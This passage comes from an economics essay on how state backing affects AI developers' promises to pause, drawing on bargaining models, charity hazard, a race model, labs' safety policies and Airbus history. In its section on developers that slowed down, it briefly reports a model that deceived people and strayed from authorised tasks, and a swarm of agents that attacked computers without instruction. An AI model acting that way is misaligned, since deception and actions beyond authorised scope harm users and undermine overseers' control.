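manager: απ + T − wL − b.

L is the number of unneeded workers, w is their wage, and B(L) is the value to the politician of the support their jobs bring. T is the subsidy, net of what the treasury gets back as a shareholder, and C(T) is its political cost. The firm's profit before the extra wages and the subsidy is π, and α is the share owned by managers and private shareholders. The last term, b, is any bribe the manager pays the politician.

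The most important assumption is that C(T), the harm a subsidy of T does to the politician who grants it, is usually smaller than T. A subsidy of 10 hurts the politician by less than 10 because the money is other people's.

The same bargain can be about training instead of jobs. A minister might want a developer to keep training after a worrying test result, while its manager would rather pause. If continuing is worth 15 to the minister, and each unit of subsidy causes him half a unit of political trouble, he is willing to pay up to 30. If the manager needs at least 5 to change her mind, they can agree on any subsidy between 5 and 30. If the minister were spending his own money, he would pay at most 15. A minister who wanted a pause could use public money to buy one in the same way.

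Managers can also make the first offer to politicians. Shleifer and Vishny describe private firms in Europe and the United States that get subsidies and tax breaks in return for hiring more people or building in a particular area. OpenAI's offer of a stake would fit this pattern if it was meant to win political favour.

A politician who controls the firm's decisions, whether through ownership or regulation, can make it hire until its profits are gone, but if the manager controls them, the politician has to pay for each concession. Shleifer and Vishny therefore find that, without bribes, moving control from politicians to managers reduces unneeded jobs but raises subsidies. They also find that a private firm under tight political control can have more unneeded workers than a state-owned one, because the politician can make private shareholders pay part of the cost.

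Private ownership alone wouldn't protect a developer that wanted to pause, because officials who could threaten its licences or export permits could push it to continue at its shareholders' expense. The US government's stake in Intel is nearly the opposite case, because it gave the government so little control. Officials with a similar stake in an AI developer would probably have to offer something in exchange for what they wanted.

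If bribes were unlimited, ownership and control wouldn't affect the outcome, because the two sides would always choose what was best for them jointly and split the gains in cash. Shleifer and Vishny consider this unrealistic because bribery is usually illegal and no court will enforce the deal, so a politician can take the money and then repeat the demand. A minister's quiet assurance that a developer may pause whenever it needs to has the same weakness.

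Formal contracts don't always survive either. Shleifer and Vishny report that in French-speaking Africa, politicians often cancelled managers' incentive contracts once the managers began to lay people off, and ordered a return to the old policies. Similarly, a contract that rewarded an AI executive for pausing could be popular for years and then be cancelled soon after the first pause.

Shleifer and Vishny describe a "decency constraint" that partly limits these bargains. A government can't openly subsidise a highly profitable firm, because enriching wealthy shareholders would cause a scandal. Loss-making firms escape the constraint, since politicians can say they are saving jobs. AI companies may be treated less leniently, since the White House ruled out a bailout even though OpenAI was losing money.

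### How state backing changes the cost of a pause

These theories are mostly about starting and finishing projects. In an invented example that applies them to a pause, a developer gets a worrying test result. Pausing would cost it 30, much of that in ground lost to rivals. If it carries on, its expected loss from accidents and lawsuits is 10. The expected harm to everyone else is 40, but the developer doesn't pay for that. It carries on because 10 is less than 30, even though a pause would cost 30 and prevent 50 of expected harm.

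A private developer without state backing has the same reason to continue. State backing starts to matter when someone tries to change that incentive.

| Arrangement | Cost of pausing | Cost of carrying on | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine and no state help | 30 | 10 | Carries on |
| Fine of 25 for carrying on | 30 | 35 | Pauses |
| The same fine, which the state refunds | 30 | 10 | Carries on |
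| The same fine, and the state covers accident losses | 30 | 25 | Carries on |
| No fine, and the state pays 25 towards a pause | 5 | 10 | Pauses |
| No fine, and the state pays 25 towards a pause and covers accident losses | 5 | 0 | Carries on |

More generally, the developer pauses when

P − s < (1 − r)D + (1 − q)F.

P is the cost of pausing, and s is the part the state pays. D is the developer's expected loss from carrying on, and r is the share the state covers. F is the fine, and q is the developer's estimate of the chance that the state will refund it.

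The fine needs to cost the developer more than 20 in expectation, which is the gap between 30 and 10. A fine of 25 does so only while q is below 20 percent, so a developer that thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a refund carries on. Kornai's definition matters here because an expectation far too weak for a bank to lend against can be enough to cancel a penalty's deterrent effect. A government could also refund the fine indirectly, by collecting it in full and then signing a slightly more generous contract with the same company.

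Paying the developer to pause requires much more trust. If the 25 isn't guaranteed, pausing looks cheaper to the developer only if it believes the chance of receiving the money is above 80 percent. A vague understanding that the government looks after its champion could therefore stop a fine from working without making a pause affordable. The government would have to put its support for a pause in writing, and probably pay quickly.

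Whether state backing strengthens or weakens a promise to pause depends on which losses the state insures. A blanket promise to support the company covers its losses whether it pauses or continues, so the developer may still continue, as the last row of the table shows.

Paying for pauses makes risky projects more attractive to start, as Dewatripont and Maskin's model suggests. Take a training run with an even chance of earning 20 and an even chance of a bad test result, which leads to a pause that costs 30. If the developer expects to pay the full 30, the run loses 5 on average, so the developer doesn't start it. If the state pays 25 of the 30, the run earns the developer 7.5 on average and goes ahead. The state would then pay for a pause half the time, on a run that nobody would have tried without its help. A government might accept that expense to get the pauses, but it would want some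 say over which runs begin.

A private investor could also refund a developer's fine, and might want to if the model were valuable enough, but it has much less reason to pay for a pause. Spending 25 to prevent 40 of harm to the public is worthwhile for a government, whereas an investor would be spending its own money to protect strangers. A private developer may therefore be easier to punish than a state-backed one, and harder to help with the cost of pausing. Punishment is also limited, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, and a very large accident could bankrupt it whether it had been careful or reckless.

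### Charity hazard

In the table, the state covers accident losses, though it seldom has to offer this explicitly. After a disaster, governments tend to help because refusing would be unbearable, and those who expect the help take less care beforehand. Economists call this charity hazard, or the Samaritan's dilemma.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the idea to frontier AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a stake in the subject. He argues that a government can't credibly commit to refusing help to a critical industry or to the victims of a major disaster, so it is everyone's insurer of last resort, usually for free. Sam Altman had already used the phrase "insurer of last resort" about AI.

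Governments have tried to charge for the risks they cover. The American flood insurance programme collects premiums but has struggled to match them to the risk. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which shares insurers' losses after an attack, doesn't try to price the risk at all. Trout cites evidence that it makes insurers less careful than similar schemes do in other rich countries. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government agreed to cover nuclear operators for losses beyond their private insurance, then phased out that cover and had operators insure one another instead. Trout also credits the terrorism and nuclear schemes with drawing in private insurance, because companies accepted more responsibility upfront once they knew its limit. An explicit promise of support with a stated limit may be safer than a vague expectation of rescue with no limit, even though the government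 has promised more on paper.

According to Trout, charity hazard affects AI developers only if a disaster would be large enough to force an emergency response and the government sees the industry as too important to lose. He considers the first condition already met, given warnings about biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, and thinks the second is becoming easier to argue every year. Both conditions concern the industry as a whole, so the government could still let an individual company fail, as David Sacks argued.

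A government can also help a developer that isn't bankrupt. It might contain the damage, compensate victims, or give the developer favourable loans and contracts so that it can recover faster. Any of these would spare the developer costs. But governments don't always pay. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that the government's charity seemed quite limited, although the companies did rely on its emergency services and funds.

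A disaster might also turn the government against the industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators became much stricter, and the industry's growth slowed. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout points out that the more one expects a backlash, the less one should expect a bailout, since each partly rules out the other. But both can happen, as they did after 2008, when the American government rescued banks and then tightened the rules for them.

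In the pause example, suppose a bailout would reduce the developer's expected accident loss from 10 to zero, while a backlash would double it to 20. If the two are equally likely, the expected loss is again 10, and the fine of 25 works again. Fear of a backlash could therefore offset charity hazard if executives take the possibility seriously. Trout doubts that they will, because the industry is young, has had no major accident, and attracts unusually optimistic founders.

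The backlash after an accident hurts careful firms as well as careless ones. American nuclear operators learned after Three Mile Island that one badly run plant could damage all of them, and they set up a body to inspect one another. If a country had five large developers, each might expect the other four to suffer most of the backlash from its mistake. A sole national champion would suffer nearly all of it, so it has a stronger reason to avoid an accident. But it also has more reason to expect leniency, because its government would have no other developer to turn to.

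## Can any developer promise to stop while its rivals continue?

Even a developer that expects no rescue has a strong reason to break a promise to pause, because its rivals can use the time to overtake it. Private and state-backed developers both face that pressure, so state backing doesn't explain every weak promise. Two papers from late 2026 by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, try to estimate how strong the pressure is. Their numbers describe an illustrative scenario, not any real company.

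### What a month of delay costs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines three identical developers in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. If all three put half their computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

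A developer that finishes sooner earns its money sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, such as leading the market. But a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three companies. Gan's central concept is the hurdle, the amount of danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept the delay.

Suppose the catastrophe risk would fall by about 3 percent if all three developers took a month longer. A developer that waits alone achieves only a third of that reduction, which raises its expected value by about 1 percent. Getting its money a month later lowers its expected value by 0.25 percent. Falling behind also cuts its chance of winning the prize from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent, a relative loss of 5 percent. Because the prize is half of everything at stake, this lowers its expected value by another 2.5 percent. The developer would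 lose 2.75 percent to gain 1 percent, so it refuses to wait.

If all three wait together, nobody falls behind. Each then pays 0.25 percent to gain 3 percent, and they all accept.

In general, let V be the reduction in hazard, or accumulated danger, if everyone takes a month longer. N is the number of developers, r the monthly cost of receiving money later, κ how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π the prize's share of the total value at stake. A developer in a race accepts the month if

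V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

whereas under a common rule that binds everyone, the month is worth accepting if

V ≥ r.

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month for a racing developer, about 33 times the 0.25 percent under a common rule.

The excess speed has two sources. Each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the hurdle, and wants to take the prize from them, which adds 7.5. The two sources also reinforce each other. Without the contest for the prize, the developers would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research. If the contest remained but each developer had to count all the danger it created, they would put in 3.1 percent. With both sources present, they put in 50 percent.

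Gan chose κ so that the developers would race at 50 percent, so the 7.5 isn't independent evidence that competition is fierce. The racing hurdle also depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

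### What one developer achieves by slowing down alone

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down and its rivals respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for one, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
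| A common rule sets no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A developer that slows down alone achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that would result if the same restraint bound every developer. In Gan's contest formula, its chance of winning the prize would fall from one third to about 1 percent. A promise to slow down alone would be hard to believe, because the developer would gain by speeding up again at any point.

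Still, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent would greatly benefit everyone else. The rivals also slow down a little in this scenario, because the prize is worth less if nobody survives. Gan's results therefore suggest that pausing alone does a lot of good, contrary to the common claim that it is pointless, but that the company that tried it would almost certainly lose the race.

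### Six ways to slow down

A promise to go slower also has to specify what the developer will do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules, most of them taken or adapted from the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What the developer does | What an outsider must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent | How the developer classifies its computing, and the published research |
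| Pause, with everything going to customers | Stops both capability and safety research | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Moves computing power from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped, and that the "safety" computing does safety research |
| Lag | Uses only older models to help with capability research, for example nine months old | Which model the researchers use |
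| Safety floor | Moves computing power from customers to safety research, leaving capability research alone | How the developer classifies its computing, and the published research |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down as much as necessary to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a limit, for example 1 percent | The danger itself, as judged by outside assessors |

The ceiling is the most direct promise of safety, but it is the hardest to check and is hard to combine with a promise to rejoin the race in time. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, so Gan allows 12 months of delay on top of the 18 months that development takes at full speed.

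In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if safety research made no progress. Meeting the ceiling therefore requires halving the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power in safety research, so this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, but if it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

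A developer can come close to the best possible plan by first putting everything into safety research, then following its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for that path instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. The plan needs safety research to be at most 21 percent more productive than the bare minimum. At that level of productivity, a version of the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. But they would get nothing for the first two years, which a private company would struggle to survive.

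A developer that promises a lag or a fixed split of its computing power knows roughly how much progress it will give up, though not how much safety it will gain. A developer that promises to stay under a risk ceiling could be delayed for years if safety research makes too little progress. Many companies' promises to pause "until it is safe" resemble a risk ceiling, so they are especially hard to believe while rivals continue.

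### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections weren't ready before models reached the next level of danger.

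For more than two years Anthropic kept that commitment while loosening some of the rules around it. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full safety assessments from three months to six, after finding that its latest one was three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level one level in advance. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard needn't stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. But the changes show how a company can make a promise easier to keep without altering it.

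Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the commitment in February. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix lists three situations involving competitors.

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
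| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop" such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their protections, and "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" |
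| A competitor has a better protection | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, though it will "not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" |

The appendix requires no delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. A pause would probably matter most in that situation, which may well be the present one. Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

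Later versions left these conditions in place. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now in version 3.4, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but Anthropic could keep that commitment without ever pausing.

Anthropic has also changed the trigger. Originally, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July, Anthropic specified that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady or slowed it. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

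On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model hadn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about future research and the other about a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. If so, whether Anthropic must delay now depends mostly on what it believes about its competitors, which outsiders can't check.

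The people who make the promise can also change it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Individual decisions have a somewhat firmer safeguard. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve.

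### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In February it said that this situation "has not yet arisen" but that it wanted to prepare for it.

Anthropic also had practical reasons. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people. It also expected that it couldn't meet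 some of the later requirements alone. The research institute RAND says the strictest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

In June the company added that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change who leads. According to Quartz, it said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

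Gan's race model supports part of this argument. In the model, a developer that restrains itself while others race loses the lead, and its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. But the model doesn't show that the world becomes less safe. Its developers are all equally careful, so it can't test Anthropic's claim that careless ones would take over. One developer's restraint would make the world less safe only if the harm from losing a careful leader outweighed the benefit of a slower race, and Anthropic hasn't shown that it would.

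Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the AI companies created the problem they now cite. He argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to some of its competitors, since Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws.

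Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that others feel pressure to copy, which he calls a race to the top. He says this also works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz adds that a company at the front encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

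### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its promises depend on its competitors. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

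Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three for an outsider to monitor, because a competitor's release is public. OpenAI starts with a duty to keep safeguards, which a competitor's carelessness can relax, while Anthropic starts with no duty to delay and acquires one only if its competitors are far behind or very careful. Schelling's house buyer needed a third party with little reason to release him from his bet, but a rival can help release OpenAI from its duty by behaving badly.

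### Developers that slowed down anyway

Two developers stopped voluntarily in the autumn of 2026, although this evidence suggests that none would. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

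This was a real deployment hold during a close race, and no law seems to have required it. But it concerned only one model, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back a deceptive product can also be good business, since customers might not want it. The decision shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of a month or two, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a training halt of unknown length.

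In his September essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was speeding up its own development. He also argued that a recent incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had told them to attack, could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now wanted a year or two of extra time. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, without waiting for other companies to do the same. But limits on speed, Amodei wrote, would need coordination among companies and support from governments.

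Two months later, Anthropic had unilaterally slowed down a little. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also delayed the full internal use of one model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay and that he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

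Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so the announcement also tested whether shareholders would punish a delay. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always oppose a pause.

In Gan's race model, if one of the three developers finished six weeks later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to roughly 74. The developer would lose about 4 percent of its expected value by falling behind but gain about as much from the lower risk, so it would be almost as well off overall. A year's delay would leave it clearly worse off.

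Anthropic also made one new promise about speed, which is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Gan's list includes a similar lag, with nine months as the example, and Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

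The 14-day wait is short but more believable than the 2023 promise. Its start and length are clear, evaluators inside the company may be able to check it, and Anthropic gives up little by keeping it. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it could end it without breaking its word.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so the promise depends on the judgment of the company that would have to stop.

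### A speed limit for everyone

If developers could agree on a common limit, none of them would have to slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as a measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

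Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and can gain abilities that don't show up in its perplexity score. A developer could then obey the limit while its models became more dangerous. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that the companies disagree about the unit of measurement and when to brake.

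The exchange is still encouraging, because companies that wanted only to race would have little reason to publish such figures. But in Gan's race model, each company keeping to a voluntary common limit would still gain by going faster, so someone would have to enforce the limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, covers safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and lets each company choose its own speed.

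### What state backing would have to change

A government can change both sides of a developer's calculation. Adapting Gan's formula, a developer in a race accepts a month of delay if

cV ≥ r + (1 − g)κπ(N − 1)/N.

Here c is the share of the danger from a developer's own research that it takes into account, normally one third with three developers, and g is the share of its competitive loss that the government covers. The table applies this to one developer in the three-way race. At full racing speed, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent, so the developer slows down if its hurdle is below 8.3 percent and speeds up if it is above.

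| What the government does | The developer's hurdle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| Covers half of what the developer loses by falling behind | 4.5% |
| Covers all of that loss | 0.75% |
| Makes the developer pay for the danger it creates for the others | 2.75% |
| Adds a reward for winning, so that the prize is three-quarters of what is at stake | 12% |
| Covers half of the developer's own losses from an accident | 16.5% |

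State backing strengthens a promise to pause if it compensates the developer for ground lost by pausing, and weakens it if it rewards winning or pays for accidents. Paying for accidents weakens the promise only if the government could still pay afterwards, and no state could compensate a company for the catastrophe in Gan's model. The reward for winning is probably the more serious problem for a national champion. A government that sees the race as a matter of national survival adds to the commercial reward for winning, even if it never pays the company anything extra, because it can offer the leader contracts and favours.

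At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, compensating a developer for even half the value of a lost lead could cost more than most governments can afford, and the developer would have reason to doubt that it would be paid. It would cost a government less to bind all its developers to the same rule, so that none of them fell behind a domestic rival.

Creating a national champion could also reduce the number of competitors. The racing hurdle in Gan's model is 10.6 percent with four developers and 5 percent with two. If a country merged its three developers into one champion facing an equal foreign rival, the hurdle would fall by about half, but it would still be 20 times as high as under a common rule.

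## Did state money keep Airbus programmes going too long?

European governments built Airbus as a single champion in aircraft. It began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German manufacturers, and Spanish and British ones joined during the decade. Their governments helped to pay for a series of new airliners. Some sold badly, so the history of Airbus and its predecessors offers some evidence on whether governments that finance a champion can let its projects end.

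### How launch aid works

Launch aid is a government loan for developing a new aircraft, which the manufacturer repays mainly from sales. Each country lends to the part of the business in its own territory. In 2000 Britain proposed lending £530 million to BAE Systems, then Airbus's British partner, for the giant airliner that became the A380, according to Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. The minister responsible insisted that such an investment "is not a grant", because the manufacturer repays it at a real rate of return.

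Repayment terms differ from loan to loan. For the A320, British Aerospace had to repay £50 million on a fixed schedule and another £200 million through a levy on each sale (Hansard, 1986). The manufacturer owes the fixed payments even if nobody buys the aircraft, but the government bears the loss on the levy portion if too few sell.

A levy also gives the manufacturer an incentive to forecast high sales. Suppose a government lends 1,000, ignoring interest, and sets the levy so that the forecast sales will repay the loan. If the manufacturer forecasts 500 sales, it owes 2 per aircraft, and if it forecasts 1,000, it owes 1. If 500 aircraft then sell, the manufacturer repays the whole loan under the first forecast but only half under the second. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between governments, described this incentive at Airbus in *European Communities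 and Certain Member States* (2019).

A 1992 agreement between Europe and the United States limited launch aid to a third of an aircraft's development costs, so Airbus also had to risk a lot of its own money. Germany gave more open-ended help by protecting its Airbus partner against a weak dollar, the currency in which airlines pay for aircraft. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, expected this guarantee to cost about 240 million marks in 1990. Such a guarantee lowers the cost of continuing a programme each year, whereas Airbus spends most of a launch loan before it delivers the first aircraft.

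The United States and Europe never agreed on how generous the loans were. FlightGlobal reported an American estimate that Airbus had received $15 billion of launch aid and that the aid had saved it more than $100 billion in borrowing costs. Europe replied that Airbus had repaid over €7 billion, 40 percent more than it had received since 1992. Both could be right, since some of those repayments may have been on older loans.

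### Paying a firm to stay in the market

Economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer made a strategic argument for such subsidies in papers published in 1983 and 1985. In their models, two firms choose how much to produce or to spend on research, and a subsidy to one makes the other cut back. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, reduced the idea to a choice between building an aircraft and staying out, which he illustrated with invented numbers.

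| Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Builds | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Builds | Stays out | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out | Builds | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boeing has a head start, so without a subsidy it builds first and Airbus stays out. If Europe promises Airbus 10 for building the aircraft, Airbus will build regardless of what Boeing does. Boeing would then lose 5 by competing, so it stays out. Europe spends 10 and Airbus earns 110.

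The threat works only if Boeing expects Airbus to stay. Let q be the chance, in Boeing's eyes, that Airbus pulls out once Boeing has started to build. Boeing then competes if

100q − 5(1 − q) > 0,

which is true whenever q is above about 4.8 percent. A one-in-twenty chance of withdrawal is just enough to bring Boeing back and ruin the European plan.

A developer that promises to pause is promising to withdraw under certain conditions, at least for a while. A temporary withdrawal would be worth less to the rival than a permanent one. If it were worth 20 instead of 100, the rival would compete once it thought the chance of a pause was above 20 percent. Even so, a government that backs a developer to deter foreign competitors has a reason to want everyone to believe the developer will never pause.

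The argument for subsidy is fragile, though. In textbook slides from Pearson Addison-Wesley (2009), Boeing has a production advantage, so it makes a profit of 5 even when both firms build. A subsidy of 25 then keeps Airbus in the market without driving Boeing out, and even with the subsidy, Airbus earns only 5. A survey article, *Strategic Trade Policy* (2008), warns that intervention by several governments can leave all of them worse off. In Krugman's example, if both governments paid 10, both firms would build and earn 5 each, and each country would lose 5 after paying for the subsidy.

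Boeing never left the market to Airbus. American and Chinese AI developers seem just as unlikely to give up because a foreign government subsidises a competitor, so deterring them is probably a weak reason for a government to forbid its own developer to pause. National pride and military need are stronger reasons.

### Three aircraft that governments paid for

Concorde was a supersonic airliner built by the British Aircraft Corporation and France's Sud Aviation, whose airliner businesses later became part of Airbus. The A400M is an Airbus military transport, and the A380 was the world's largest passenger aircraft.

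| | Concorde | A400M | A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money committed | Britain and France paid nearly all development costs, which grew from an estimated £150–170 million to more than £1 billion | Seven governments ordered 180 aircraft for about €20 billion in 2003 | Governments lent about €3.5 billion |
| Warning signs | Rising estimates by 1964; the American airlines Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in 1973 | First flight nearly two years late | Almost four years without a new order by February 2018 |
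| Who could stop it | The two governments, acting together | The customers, once the delay passed a set limit | Airbus |
| What happened | The partners built 20, and only their national airlines bought any | Customers agreed to a rescue in 2010; deliveries began in 2013 | Airbus announced the end in 2019 |

### Concorde's treaty without an exit

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in a November 1962 treaty that had no clause allowing either country to leave. British ministers had favoured this, partly because they feared that France would drop out.

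Two years later, Britain itself wanted to leave. A new Labour government took office in October 1964 and decided that the aircraft was a waste of money. Its lawyers warned that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice and win heavy damages, so ministers backed down in January 1965.

Britain stayed in the Concorde project in 1964 because of its treaty with France, not because of the "Concorde fallacy", as throwing good money after bad is now called. Most of the money was still unspent, and British ministers had correctly judged the project a bad one. The treaty was a credible commitment of the kind Schelling described, and France did not want to release Britain from it, but it bound Britain to a project it should have left.

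Governments can therefore bind themselves very effectively when they want to. A government could use a treaty to commit its champion to stopping under stated conditions, but a treaty to develop AI jointly could just as easily make stopping illegal. Partners should negotiate an exit clause before signing, but at that point each is mainly worried that the other will use it.

### The A400M's unused right to cancel

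Unlike Concorde's sponsors, the governments buying the A400M had a right to cancel. Their contract fixed the price and let them withdraw if the first flight was more than 14 months late. By April 2009 the delay had passed that limit, but the governments agreed to wait.

In January 2010 Tom Enders, the head of Airbus, threatened to end the programme unless the customers paid more. That March they agreed in outline to raise the price by €2 billion and forgo penalties for the delay. They also provided €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales, and later cut the order to 170 aircraft. Airbus's parent company also took large losses.

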